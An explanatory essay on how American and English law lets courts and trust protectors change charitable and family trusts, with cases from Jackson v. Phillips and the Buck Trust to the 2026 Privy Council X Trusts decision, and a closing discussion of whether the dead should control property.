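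Early American judges often rejected both powers because they did not distinguish between them. They disliked anything that came from the English Crown, and some thought a court was taking private property when it rewrote a gift. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court added to the confusion by holding that courts could enforce charitable trusts only under an English statute of 1601, which Virginia had repealed. It abandoned that view in 1844, but in 1852 Connecticut's highest court let a gift for "indigent pious young men, preparing for the ministry" fail because the state did not allow cy-près. According to Ryan, twenty-one jurisdictions first expressly used the doctrine between 1900 and 1950.

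### A fund to end slavery, after abolition

Massachusetts accepted the judicial power much earlier. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to trustees for books, speeches and other means to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery", and another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. Some of his heirs disputed the gifts in *Jackson v. Phillips*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1867. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

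The heirs argued that Jackson's purpose was complete because he had wanted to free slaves, not to feed or educate them. The court disagreed. It described his immediate purpose as the moral education of the public and his ultimate purpose as improving the condition of Black Americans, and considered neither complete. As evidence, it cited the gift for fugitives and Jackson's hope that his trustees would become a permanent organisation.

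This description is broader than anything Jackson wrote about the $10,000. The more broadly a court describes a purpose, the more replacements will count as close to it. If Pardee wanted to teach bookkeeping, the bank might fund a course in accounting software instead, but if she wanted to help townspeople get better jobs, it could pay for a course in welding. But the court ruled that a judge may not change the donor's directions for reasons of "policy or convenience" when trustees can still follow them.

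A court official then considered how to spend the money. Four of the seven trustees wanted to give part of the larger fund to the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly newspaper with a circulation of at most 3,000. The court instead sent all that remained of it to an association that ran schools for former slaves in the South. The fugitives' fund had shrunk to $1,049.90, which went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped slavery.

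Two years later, four trustees still had not accepted this. They were willing to spend up to $5,000 on the schools but wanted to use the rest to win Black Americans the vote, which they believed was closer to what Jackson would have wanted. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court removed all four in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869). It considered itself bound by its earlier order, and added that campaigning for the vote was political and therefore not charitable. It had rejected Jackson's gift for women's suffrage in 1867 for a similar reason. One of the four was Jackson's brother. Jackson had picked these trustees himself and told them to use their discretion "without any responsibility to any one", but the court gave their knowledge of him no weight once it had approved a plan.

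In some other states, Jackson's heirs would have won. In 1871 an Indiana court considered a gift to the clergymen of the town of Delphi for the wellbeing of Black people. It found the gift too vague, held that American courts had no cy-près power, and let the property pass under the intestacy rules.

### Newer statutes in the United States

Lopez calls section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code the most important revision of cy-près since the nineteenth century. The section adds "wasteful" to the grounds for changing a purpose and removes the need to prove a wider charitable intent. When the purpose fails, the trust continues, the property does not go back to the settlor's family, and the court may use the property in a way consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes. The West Virginia Legislature's *Cy pres* explicitly directs courts to follow the donor's charitable intention "whether it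 be general or specific". Under a statute like that, it would not help Walt to argue that his mother cared only about bookkeeping.

He might do better if Pardee had included a gift over to the family. Section 413 puts a 21-year limit on such clauses, but it doesn't make a court wait 21 years before using cy-près. The Vermont General Assembly's *Cy pres*, which enacts the section with small local changes, applies the limit only to clauses that would send the property to a recipient that isn't a charity. Such a clause overrides the court's power only if, when it takes effect, the property returns to a settlor who is still alive or fewer than 21 years have passed since the trust began.

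Suppose Vermont law governs Pardee's trust, she dies in 2027, and her will gives the fund to Walt's family if the class ever has to end. If the class ends in 2040, the family takes the money. If it ends in 2060, the court may keep the money in charity despite the clause. The Maine Legislature set the limit at 50 years instead of 21, so in Maine the family would still take the money in 2060.

Going to court makes little sense for a very small fund. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, lets a charity change some restrictions without a court's approval. The fund must be more than 20 years old and worth less than $25,000, though some states have raised that limit. The restriction must be unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The charity has to notify the attorney general, wait 60 days, and then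 use the money consistently with the purposes in the gift document. A college could use this rule to turn an old $8,000 shorthand prize into a prize for another office skill. Pardee's fund is too large to qualify, and the act doesn't cover trusts that a bank manages.

States don't always apply the same test to charitable trusts and charitable corporations. According to the New York Community Trust (2024), New York accepts wastefulness as a ground for changing a restriction under its nonprofit corporation law but not under its trust law. If Pardee had lived in New York and given the $200,000 to a college instead of a bank, the restriction would have been easier to change.

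### The wider English test

England widened its test much earlier, in the Charities Act 1960, and the current version is in the Charities Act 2011. A purpose can be changed once it has stopped being a "suitable and effective" way to use the property, given both the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions, even if it is still possible to carry out. It can also be changed if it uses only part of the money, or if the area or group it was meant for is no longer suitable.

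The Charity Commission, a regulator, can approve a new purpose without a lawsuit. It has to consider how close the new purpose is to the old one and whether the charity would be useful today. When a purpose had already failed before the gift took effect, English law still requires the donor to have had a wider charitable intent before the money can go to a new purpose. If the library had closed before Pardee died, her gift might fail for lack of that intent. The requirement wouldn't apply if the class ran for a few years and then failed, because the money would already belong to charity.

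### The Buck Trust: has a gift failed if it grows too large?

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in May 1975. She left most of her estate to a trust for "the needy in Marin County" and for other charitable purposes there. Its main asset was 69,156 shares in Belridge Oil. *The San Francisco Foundation* (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, 1998) puts the gift at $7.6 million, while the tax authorities allowed a deduction of about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $3,665 each, or about $253 million. By early 1987 the trust held about $450 million, according to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987). Marin was then the second-richest county in the United States.

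The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, also served four other counties. Under a "variance power" in its rules, its committee could change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted to change Buck's restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the Foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the income in the other four counties. It argued that spending everything in Marin had become impracticable and inefficient because the fund was now so large, Marin was so rich, and the other counties needed the money more. It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs.

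At the trial in 1986, Judge Homer Thompson refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties. The Foundation also had to argue that some of its own grants in Marin had been inefficient, which infuriated the charities that had received them. In July it withdrew its request and asked to resign as trustee. Some of its supporters continued without it, so Thompson still had to rule, and in August he held that cy-près did not apply. Nobody appealed, so no higher court considered the question. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees, which exceeded the gift's value for tax purposes when Buck died.

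A gift can become too large for its purpose. Ryan cites a 1918 New York case about a trust for the upkeep of a church's bell tower, which had far more money than the tower needed. The court let the trustee spend the excess on a library inside the tower. The needs of Marin's 227,000 residents, by contrast, had no obvious limit. Paying out 5% of $450 million would have given the Buck Trust only about $100 per resident each year. The Foundation's director had written in 1983 that worthwhile applications exceeded the trust's income and would probably continue to do so for at least five years. The money could still do what Buck had asked, even if it could have done more good in the other counties.

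The Foundation's better argument was about what Buck would have wanted. John Simon, a Yale professor, pointed out that most foundations cover a wider area when they have more money to give. Buck thought she was making a gift of ordinary size for one county, and she might have wanted to share an unexpected fortune with neighbouring counties. Her lawyer, John Elliott Cook, insisted that she would have kept the restriction whatever the gift was worth. He also said that she and her husband had thought the shares were worth much more than the market price and had told him not to sell. Thompson agreed with Cook. But the Bucks could have expected the shares to rise without expecting them to sell for more than twenty times their taxable value.

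The result depended partly on the word "impracticable", whose meaning is unclear, as Tait (2018) notes. The Foundation might still have lost if the test had included the word "wasteful". The Restatement (Third) of Trusts uses that word for a fund far larger than its purpose needs, and explains that a fund isn't wasteful just because the money has a better use elsewhere. The Foundation would have had a stronger case in England, where it could have argued that Marin alone was no longer a suitable area for so large a fund.

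Buck's restriction was also looser than the dispute suggested. Her will required the trust to spend its money in Marin, but the benefits could reach people anywhere, so the trust could pay for medical research in the county that would help patients across the country. The Marin Community Foundation's *Our History* records that the new foundation took over the distributions in January 1987.

### Barnes and Fisk: art collections that needed money

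The collector Albert Barnes created a foundation near Philadelphia to teach people about art, and required its paintings to stay exactly where he had hung them. Half a century after his death in 1951, the foundation was running out of money. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let it move the collection to the centre of Philadelphia, where other charities had promised to help pay for a new building. The judge applied deviation, treating the location as a detail of how the foundation did its work. That treatment is debatable, because Barnes had fixed the position of every painting. The new building, which opened in 2012, reproduces the old arrangement of the rooms.

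Fisk University, a historically Black university in Nashville, had a similar problem. In 1949 the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave it 101 works from her late husband's collection, on condition that it keep them together and never sell them. Fisk later ran short of money. After years of litigation, the Tennessee courts used cy-près to let Fisk sell a half share in the collection to a museum in Arkansas for $30 million, and the two institutions now take turns displaying the works. *Time to Sever the Dead Hand* (Leslie, 2012) uses the case to illustrate the doctrine's drawbacks and proposes further reform.

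In both cases the original plan was physically possible, but the charity couldn't afford it. The compromises preserved much of what the donors had asked for. They also created an awkward incentive, since a charity that manages its money badly may have a stronger case for changing its donor's terms.

### Racial restrictions

Augustus Bacon, a U.S. senator from Georgia, left land to the city of Macon as a park for white people. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the park could not keep excluding Black people. The Georgia courts then had to choose between opening it to everyone and ending the trust. Bacon had written that the races should remain separate, so the courts decided that segregation was essential to his purpose and that cy-près did not apply. The park went to his heirs. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld this result, reasoning that white and Black residents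 had lost the park equally. Justice Brennan, dissenting, argued that closing a public park to avoid integration was itself discrimination.

Other courts struck out racial restrictions and kept the gifts. In 1966 a Texas court let Rice University, which its founder had created for white people, admit Black students. In *Trammell v. Elliott* (1973), the Georgia Supreme Court extended a scholarship fund for poor white students to students of any race. It found that the donor had a general wish to help poor students, and her will contained nothing like Bacon's defence of segregation.

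The intent test therefore had a perverse result, since Bacon's heirs got the land because he had explained his prejudice so clearly. Under section 413, the restriction would have become unlawful but the property would have remained in charity. A gift over to Bacon's family would not have changed this, because the trust was far more than 21 years old.

Ryan finds that Southern courts in the middle of the twentieth century typically upheld racial restrictions, while courts elsewhere removed them, with some exceptions. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to change one in 1956, and in 1959 a Michigan court let a gift to Detroit of a playground for white children fail completely. By the late twentieth century, courts had ended nearly all such restrictions. But they had not always used cy-près to that end. In 1927, a court used it to send surplus money from a Pennsylvania home for "white fatherless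 girls" to a similar cause.

### Two centuries of decisions

Ryan wanted to know which kinds of trust courts were most likely to change. Ryan and a team of research assistants found 1,561 cases in a legal database. Removing irrelevant ones, such as class actions, left over 1,300 that they could classify, dating from 1820 to 2019. They recorded each trust's purpose, whether it had a gift over or a clause returning the property to the donor's side, and whether the court used cy-près to change it. A statistical model estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

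The model's results appear to be odds ratios, which compare the odds that a court uses cy-près with and without each feature. Ryan describes them as percentage changes in likelihood, which overstates some of the effects. The last column below gives the equivalent probabilities for a trust that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of cy-près.

| Feature of the trust | Change in the odds | Chance of cy-près, if otherwise 50% |
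|---|---|---|
| Medical purpose | 2.00 times | 67% |
| Educational purpose | 1.76 times | 64% |
| General public purpose | 1.36 times | 58% |
| Private or business purpose first | 0.47 times | 32% |
| Gift over or return to the donor's side | 0.17 times | 15% |

Trusts for religion, art, libraries, museums or cemeteries showed no clear effect, and neither did trusts with racial restrictions. The effect of a gift over is easy to explain, because a donor who names a second recipient has already told the court what to do if the first plan fails. The medical and educational results are harder to explain. Ryan considers two possible explanations, that judges value hospitals and schools more than other charities and that lawyers draft those trusts better.

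Cy-près also became more common over time. Ryan reports an increase of 1.4% per decade, but the model's other figures make sense only if the increase is 1.4% per year, or about 15% per decade. The number of cases peaked between roughly 1940 and 1970 and has fallen since.

Ryan (2023), in *Confusing Cy Près*, used the same cases to examine whether judges apply the right doctrine. Judges rarely used cy-près for a merely administrative change. They were far more likely to misuse deviation to change a charity's purpose or who receives its money, which lets a court replace the purpose without asking whether the donor had any wider charitable intent. According to Sarah Waldeck's review of the article in Jotwell, courts in states with the Uniform Trust Code were only about half as likely to apply the right doctrine and more than twice as likely to apply the wrong one.

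The Code may be partly responsible, because judges may be applying to charities the wider power that section 412 gives them in private trusts. The Code also blurs the line between the two doctrines. According to a handbook excerpt on JD Supra, it is hard to say how sections 412 and 413 differ when an investment restriction is harming a charity.

These results cover only published opinions. A routine request that nobody opposes may never produce one, so disputed and unusual cases are probably overrepresented. The researchers also had to decide whether each term was administrative and whether the judge had used the right doctrine, and lawyers disagree about both questions, as the Barnes case shows. The comparison between states doesn't prove that the Code caused the errors, because states chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may already have differed from the others.

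### Does cy-près deter donors?

Supporters of wider cy-près argue that charitable money should do some good. Donors' restrictions are allowed to last forever because they benefit the public, as Eason (2010) notes, and that reason weakens when a restriction no longer produces much public benefit. The usual objection is that donors will give less if they expect courts to change their plans. Some American judges may have resisted cy-près in the nineteenth century partly for this reason. Ryan adds that inconsistent decisions could make donors distrust the courts.

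There is little evidence on whether broader cy-près discourages charitable giving. Dale knew of no data on the question in 1987 and suggested checking whether giving in Britain fell after the 1960 Act widened cy-près there. In 2024 Waldeck still listed the effect on giving as a subject for future research. She also wondered whether optimistic donors ever imagine that their trusts will need changing. If they don't, the rules for changing failed trusts can't discourage them from giving.

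Community foundations had long advertised their variance powers as a protection against the dead hand, which suggests they thought some donors would like the flexibility. A few months after the Buck ruling, their national organisation placed an advertisement in the *New York Times Book Review* that promised a gift would always carry out its original purpose and did not mention variance powers.

Cook testified that he would not have recommended the San Francisco Foundation to Buck if he had known about its variance power. This is evidence that flexibility can affect whom a donor trusts with the money, but not that Buck would have given less. She had no children, and all five wills she signed between 1961 and 1973 created a charitable foundation for Marin. Dale suggests that such disputes may mainly affect drafting, with donors adding a sentence saying that a restriction applies however large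 the gift becomes.

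## Trust protectors: living overseers with power to amend

Pardee could have spared her family some visits to court by naming a trust protector, someone other than the trustee who has power under the trust's terms to oversee, direct or amend it. Suppose her will names Ruth as protector of the family trust. Carl still owns the savings and manages them day to day. But Ruth can dismiss him, veto payments of principal, move the trust to another state, amend its terms, add beneficiaries and end the trust.

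Pardee gives Ruth these powers in advance, and she doesn't need a judge to use them. Suppose Walt marries his girlfriend, who belongs to a different church. Equitable deviation won't remove the marriage condition, because Pardee foresaw this. If Ruth has a general power to amend, she can delete the condition by signing a document. She doesn't have to prove that circumstances have changed, and no court has to appoint a guardian to represent Walt's future children, as one did for the children in *Pulitzer*. A narrower power, such as one to correct drafting mistakes, wouldn't let her delete the condition.

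### From offshore trusts to American statutes

Families who moved money to places like Bermuda and Jersey usually had to rely on a local trust company they had never met. Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, explain that settlors therefore wanted someone who knew the family to keep a check on the trustee. These protectors became common in offshore trusts from the mid to late 1980s, and they often had a veto over payments of capital.

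American settlors had long used "advisers" to direct a trust's investments or run a family business. When the Uniform Trust Code approved protectors in 2000, its official comment still associated the word mainly with offshore trusts. The comment added that protectors usually had greater powers than advisers, sometimes including the power to amend or end the trust.

State legislatures then wrote their own rules, which differed widely. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission approved a model statute, the Uniform Directed Trust Act. A directed trust gives someone other than the trustee a power over the trust. Morley and Sitkoff, who drafted the act's official comments, explain it in *Making Directed Trusts Work* (2018).

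### Is the protector a fiduciary?

Suppose Ruth vetoes a payment for Walt's nursing care because she is angry with him. If she is a fiduciary, Walt can ask a court to intervene and make her pay for any loss. If she holds the veto as a personal power, he may have no remedy.

The act calls a protector a "trust director" and gives her the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. Ruth would have to be loyal to the beneficiaries and take proper care when she amended the trust. Pardee could relax those duties only as far as she could relax a trustee's.

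But the act exempts powers to appoint or remove trustees, because lawyers had put such powers in trusts long before directed trusts became popular. The holder can usually remove a trustee without giving a reason. If Carl knows that Ruth can replace him whenever she likes, a phone call from her may be as effective as a formal direction, and she would owe none of a director's duties. The act also presumes that a non-trustee who can choose who receives trust property is not a fiduciary, unless the trust's terms indicate otherwise.

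States disagree about whether a settlor may remove the protector's duties altogether. Morley and Sitkoff's 2018 survey shows how far the rules vary.

| Law | Protector's duties | Duty of a trustee who follows directions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Same as a trustee's | To avoid wilful misconduct |
| Delaware | Fiduciary, unless the trust's terms provide otherwise | To avoid wilful misconduct |
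| South Dakota | None by default for a "protector", but mandatory for investment and distribution advisers | None |
| New Hampshire | Mandatory duty to act in good faith | None |

Morley and Sitkoff point out that Delaware's rule has an odd result. A settlor can free a trust director from every fiduciary duty, but can't free the trustee who carries out the director's orders from the duty to avoid wilful misconduct. In 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a director because the trust's terms made the role non-fiduciary.

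### What remains of the trustee's duty

Under the Uniform Directed Trust Act, Carl must take reasonable action to carry out Ruth's directions, but he doesn't have to judge whether they are reasonable. He must refuse only if obeying would be wilful misconduct. If Ruth tells him to put the whole fund into one risky restaurant, he probably has to do it, and Walt's claim is against Ruth. If Carl knows that she secretly owns the restaurant and wants to drain the trust, he should refuse.

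Delaware defines wrongdoing narrowly, as malicious conduct or conduct designed to defraud or to gain an unconscionable advantage, according to Greenleaf Trust, a trust company. A Delaware trustee who makes the decision but needs an adviser's consent is also liable for gross negligence. Under the Missouri Revised Statutes (2013), a trustee who follows a protector's written direction is liable only for bad faith or reckless indifference, and by default doesn't have to warn the beneficiaries.

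The official notes in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2019) argue that beneficiaries get more protection, because the director has all of a trustee's usual duties and the trustee keeps a small one. Beneficiaries are owed more duties in total, but if the trustee is a bank and Ruth has only $20,000 in assets, Walt would much rather have a claim against the bank.

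### A protector who did nothing

A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. His lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred his claim to another lawyer, J. Michael Ponder, who won a large settlement. The money went into a trust that McLean's grandmother set up to supplement his government benefits. Ponder became its protector, with power to remove and appoint trustees. When the original trustees resigned in 1999, he appointed Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. All three had referred clients to Ponder for years, and Davis and his firm had received part of the resulting fees.

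McLean's mother later sued, alleging that Ponder failed to stop the trustees from misspending the money after McLean and his lawyer told him about it in 2000, and that the trust lost more than $500,000. Ponder answered that he had the power to remove trustees but no duty to supervise them, and the trial court agreed.

In *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (Burrell and Rahmeyer, 2009), three appeal judges each wrote an opinion. Burrell sent the case back for trial because the trust's terms made Ponder a fiduciary and excused only actions he took in good faith, so he might be liable for acting in bad faith. Burrell left open whether Ponder owed his duty to McLean or to the trust itself. Rahmeyer agreed reluctantly, and did not accept that a right to remove trustees implies a duty to do so. Parrish also agreed reluctantly, and called trusts "dangerous devices" when they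 create roles that the law has not yet defined.

The trial judge then found that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the trust's purposes. Ponder still won in the Missouri Court of Appeals (*Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder*, 2013). According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the main reason was that the trust had no evidence linking his failure to act to its losses.

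The trial judge's rule gives protectors a reason not to ask for the accounts, which may reveal misconduct that they then can't ignore. According to an article on JD Supra, the Uniform Directed Trust Act gives directors an affirmative duty to act. But the act would not have helped McLean, because it excludes the powers to remove and appoint trustees, which were the only powers Ponder had.

### A protector who rewrote the trust during a lawsuit

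Zaven Minassian left a trust in Florida mainly to support his wife, Paula. After he died in 2010, she was its only trustee, with discretion to spend the fund on her own health, education and maintenance. His two children accused her of mismanaging it and sued. Paula replied that they had no right to sue because they were not beneficiaries of the trust she was managing. She argued that it would end when she died and anything left would go into new trusts for them. The judge found the wording unclear and let the case continue.

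Zaven had also given Paula the power to appoint a protector, who could correct ambiguities and drafting errors. She now appointed the lawyer who had drafted the trust. He amended it to state that the children's shares would come from a new trust, the position she was arguing in court.

The trial judge struck down the amendment, but Warner (2014) reversed that decision for a Florida appeals court in *Paula Minassian v. Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian*. She agreed with Paula that the text was ambiguous. The lawyer had discussed the plan with Zaven twice and testified that the couple's lives had "revolved around horse racing and legal gambling". Zaven wanted Paula to be able to keep living that way, and had expected his children to object. He had also chosen to have a protector resolve unclear terms, so Warner thought that having a court resolve them instead would violate his intent.

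The lawyer may well have been right about what Zaven wanted, since nobody contradicted his evidence. But Paula chose him during a lawsuit against her, and he had created the ambiguity he corrected. A judge with those connections would have had to withdraw from the case.

The amendment did less for Paula than she had hoped. According to Midpage's summary of a later appeal, the Florida court held that the children could still challenge improper or arbitrary spending.

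In a 2013 Bermuda case, the protector had a more direct conflict of interest because he was also the trust's main beneficiary. He refused to let another beneficiary see the trust's accounts. The trust's terms freed him from any fiduciary duty, but the court held that he still had to use this veto in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries. To prevent such conflicts, the Missouri Revised Statutes (2020) bar a trust's settlor, beneficiaries and serving trustees from being its protector, though this rule would not have disqualified the lawyer Paula chose.

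### Deciding afresh or only checking: the X Trusts

Some protectors can't amend the trust but can refuse consent to the trustee's proposals. What if a proposal is lawful and sensible, but the protector thinks it is wrong?

The question arose over a group of family trusts worth billions of pounds, which the courts call the X Trusts to protect the family's privacy. The family began creating them in the 1950s. Almost all of them acquired protectors in the 1990s, when their administration moved from England, mainly to Bermuda. The trustees needed the protectors' consent to pay out capital, or to sell or vote the trusts' large shareholding in one company.

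From 2017, the trustees developed a plan to divide everything between two branches of the family, with two-thirds to one-third as the starting point. The protectors, which were Jersey companies, were inclined to refuse. They considered the split unfair and feared that the shares would lose value if the branches didn't coordinate their votes. They also didn't know whether the division would be revocable.

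In 2021 the trustees asked the Bermuda court which of two roles the protectors had. In the "narrow role", a protector checks only whether reasonable, properly informed trustees could have made the decision, and must consent if they could. In the "wider role", a protector also judges the merits. The narrow role would probably have obliged the protectors to consent, because reasonable people can disagree about how to divide a fortune.

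Two Bermuda courts chose the narrow role, in 2021 and 2023. They worried that a wider role would duplicate the trustees' work and cause deadlock. Sir Michael Birt, a Jersey judge, reached the opposite conclusion in a case about another family's two trusts. He reasoned that a settlor who wanted only a check on rationality would appoint someone with legal training, not a trusted friend. For example, a trustee's decision to give a large sum to a young grandchild may be rational, but it could be just what the settlor expected the protector to prevent.

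On 19 March 2026 the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, unanimously chose the wider role. Briggs and Richards started from the ordinary meaning of a consent requirement. If a tenant needs a landlord's consent to keep a pet, the landlord can refuse for any reason, unless the lease or a statute limits refusal. The X Trusts contained no such limit, and some of their terms made little sense if the protectors were there only to stop unlawful acts. For instance, the protectors could give up their powers permanently, and if two protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after consulting them, even if one believed the plan was unlawful.

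This is only a default rule, so a settlor can still specify the narrow role. A fiduciary protector also can't use a veto for personal gain, or to win concessions on matters that don't need the protector's consent. Birt added that a protector should not force the trustee into a decision by insisting on one outcome. The Privy Council accepted the possibility of deadlock because the settlor had deliberately built it into the trust. It did not decide whether the proposed split was fair.

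The argument from the wording is convincing. Birt's point about trusted friends fits the X Trusts less well, because their protectors are companies. But in *The role of the protector*, Macfarlanes, a law firm that acted in the case, treats the wider role as the starting point for any fiduciary protector with a standard consent power.

### Vacancies and successors

Protectors die, resign and lose capacity, and some trusts can't work without one. In *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man case from the 1990s, the trustee needed a protector's consent for crucial decisions, and the court held that it could appoint a protector just as it could appoint a trustee. The X Trusts instead suspend the consent requirements while the office is vacant. Payments can continue during a vacancy, but a trustee who expects a veto has a reason to wait for one. The Uniform Directed Trust Act applies the same rules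 to filling a protector vacancy as to filling a trustee vacancy.

Many protectors choose their own successors. Ponder did so when he resigned, and the protectors of the X Trusts can too. Pardee might give Ruth wide powers because Ruth knew her well, but Ruth's successor would have the same powers and may never have met Pardee. If each protector serves for 25 years, a trust that lasts 350 years will have fourteen protectors, and probably only the first two could have known the settlor. A company can hold the office for longer, and perhaps an AI system could one day, but the settlor can't know who will run the company in a century.

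A court may be able to remove a protector who becomes a problem. According to an article on Mondaq, the court in the *Billevese Trust* case held that it could do so without proof of misconduct, though it should be cautious. The beneficiaries would still have to go to court, which the protector was meant to make unnecessary.

### Does a protector loosen the settlor's control or extend it?

A protector can remedy rigid instructions, because a living person can notice that the glassworks has failed or that Walt is ill, and change the terms. But O'Brien, in *Law Firms as Trust Directors*, sees directed trusts as part of a trend towards giving settlors more control over the wealth they pass on. A protector could also keep enforcing the settlor's wishes for decades.

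A Jersey court rejected that second role in 2012, when it removed a protector and blamed the trouble on his "misconceived view of himself as the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". It held that his main duty was to the beneficiaries. Yet Birt defended the wider role partly because it lets a protector hold the trustee to the settlor's wishes. The Privy Council requires loyalty to the beneficiaries rather than the settlor, but accepts that a protector may block decisions that stray too far from the family's expectations. The difference may be small in practice, because a protector who thinks the settlor was wise can sincerely conclude that a grandchild is better off waiting for the money.

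*Minassian* fits the view that protectors extend the settlor's control. Zaven's protector could disadvantage some beneficiaries to further Zaven's "probable wishes", and he used his power to settle an argument about what Zaven had meant, not to adapt the trust to new circumstances. The X Trusts are harder to classify because the protectors used their own judgment rather than following a dead person's orders, but a veto can only keep the existing arrangement in place. *McLean* supports neither view, because the protector McLean depended on allegedly did nothing.

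Whether a protector loosens or preserves the settlor's control therefore depends largely on which powers the settlor grants. Ruth could free the family from Pardee's instructions entirely if she had the power to end the trust, but if she had only a veto, she could just stop Carl from departing from them.

Pardee could even use a protector to avoid the rules on marriage conditions. She could leave the condition out of her will, give Ruth the power to choose which relatives receive money, and privately tell her to pay Walt nothing if he married outside the church. The will would then contain no condition for a court to strike down. In *Fox*, the Ontario court stopped a widow from using her discretion as a trustee in much this way. But Ruth would not be a trustee, and if she held her power personally rather than as a fiduciary, Walt would find it much harder to stop her.

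## Should the dead control property, and for how long?

Ruth can free Walt from the marriage condition only if Pardee gave her that power. Whether the law should have let Pardee bind him at all is a moral and economic question. Alexander's *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* explains why no rule can satisfy everyone. When a donor restricts what the recipient may do with a gift, a court must protect either the donor's freedom or the recipient's.

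The traditional case for the donor treats a will as a delayed gift. Pardee could have given Walt her savings while she was alive, with or without conditions, and he could have refused them. On this view, the delay makes no difference. Hugo Grotius and John Locke both believed that owners have a natural right to leave property as they please once they have provided for their children, according to *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* (Hirsch and Wang, 1992).

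The argument works only if Pardee still has something to give after she dies. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought that natural ownership ended at death. He argued that if an owner had a natural right to control property for even a moment afterwards, the right would also last for a million ages, which he considered absurd. Lam cites Max Weber's observation that, before the United States, only republican Rome and England had given owners nearly complete freedom to choose their heirs. That rarity makes it hard to call this freedom an obvious part of ownership, though it doesn't show that the freedom is wrong. Most modern defenders of control after death argue instead that it does some good.

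### Saving, family care and knowledge

The thirteenth-century jurist Henry de Bracton argued that people work and save more if they can choose who gets their property. Hirsch and Wang accept the logic but doubt that the effect is large. People also accumulate money for prestige, for power and out of habit, and heirs who expect a fortune may work less. When Hirsch and Wang wrote, economists disagreed about the evidence. A 1991 study of life insurance and annuities found a strong wish to leave money behind, while a 1987 study of how older people save found no sign of one.

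Bracton also thought that the power to disinherit encourages children to look after their parents. Lam calls this "a perversity only an economist could conjure up". Hirsch and Wang make the more useful objection that poor families look after each other too, so much of the care would probably happen anyway, and that some hopeful heirs provide attention nobody wants. The argument also can't justify controlling people who aren't born yet, such as Pardee's great-grandchildren, who will never be able to look after her.

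A better argument is that owners know their families. Pardee may know that Walt is careless with money, and no legislature does. But wills go out of date, few testators get help from an experienced estate planner, and testators don't bear the consequences of their decisions. As Hobhouse pointed out, an owner's knowledge also doesn't extend to later generations.

Hirsch and Wang therefore conclude that the incentive to save is the only traditional argument that could support control without a time limit. John Stuart Mill thought even this incentive was weak. He accepted that some people work harder in the hope of founding a dynasty, but believed that anyone able to make a large fortune already had enough reason to try.

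### What a donor loses if control ends after a century

A simple calculation shows how much a time limit might weaken the incentive. Suppose a donor values each year of control equally, except for a 3% discount for each year the donor has to wait. The years after the first hundred then make up 1/1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of the value of controlling the property forever. The table gives the share of that value a donor would lose under different limits. Nineteen years is the limit Thomas Jefferson proposed for laws and public debts.

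| Discount rate | Control ends after 19 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 61% | 37% |
| 3% | 57% | 23% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 0.8% |

At ordinary discount rates, a donor loses very little from a limit of a century but a great deal from Jefferson's limit. The effect on saving is probably smaller still, because control is only one reason people save.

The result depends on valuing every year equally. A donor who cares more about grandchildren than about strangers in 2200 would lose even less. But if the fund's payments grow by 2% a year and the donor values them in proportion, the loss after a century rises from 5% to 38%. The calculation also doesn't fit donors who want a permanent memorial and so value permanence itself. They are probably more common among those who endow a college than among those who provide for a son.

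### Promises to the dead

Carl agreed to carry out Pardee's terms when he became trustee. If he ignores them because she can no longer complain, he seems to have done something wrong, even if nobody loses money.

Adam Smith explained this feeling as "a kind of piety for the dead". People like to carry out a friend's last wishes, and would be unhappy to think others might ignore their own. But he thought the feeling wore off within years or even months, and that nobody cares about the will of a man who died a century ago. Lam also points out that a promise to a dying person is no more absolute than any other, and that whoever made it may have to break it if keeping it would seriously harm someone.

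A promise also binds only the person who made it, so Carl's promise does not bind Walt's grandchildren. The argument is therefore a better reason for a trustee to be honest than for the law to keep a family under the same terms for centuries. It applies more strongly to a university that accepted a restricted gift, because the university could have turned the money down.

### Can anyone harm a dead person?

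Some philosophers think Carl would wrong Pardee herself. The usual examples of wronging the dead are spreading a malicious lie about a dead woman or throwing away a manuscript she had hoped to publish. The obvious objection is that the dead no longer exist, so there is nobody to harm.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg at first argued that some interests survive the person who had them, but he later gave up this position, as Lechterman (2023) notes in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg still believed in posthumous harm, but he said that the victim is the person who was once alive. On this account, if Pardee spent thirty years building a fund for her grandchildren and Carl steals it after she dies, then she spent those years on a project that was going to fail, and her life went worse than she knew. Carl's theft doesn't change the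 past, but it makes it true that her work was for nothing.

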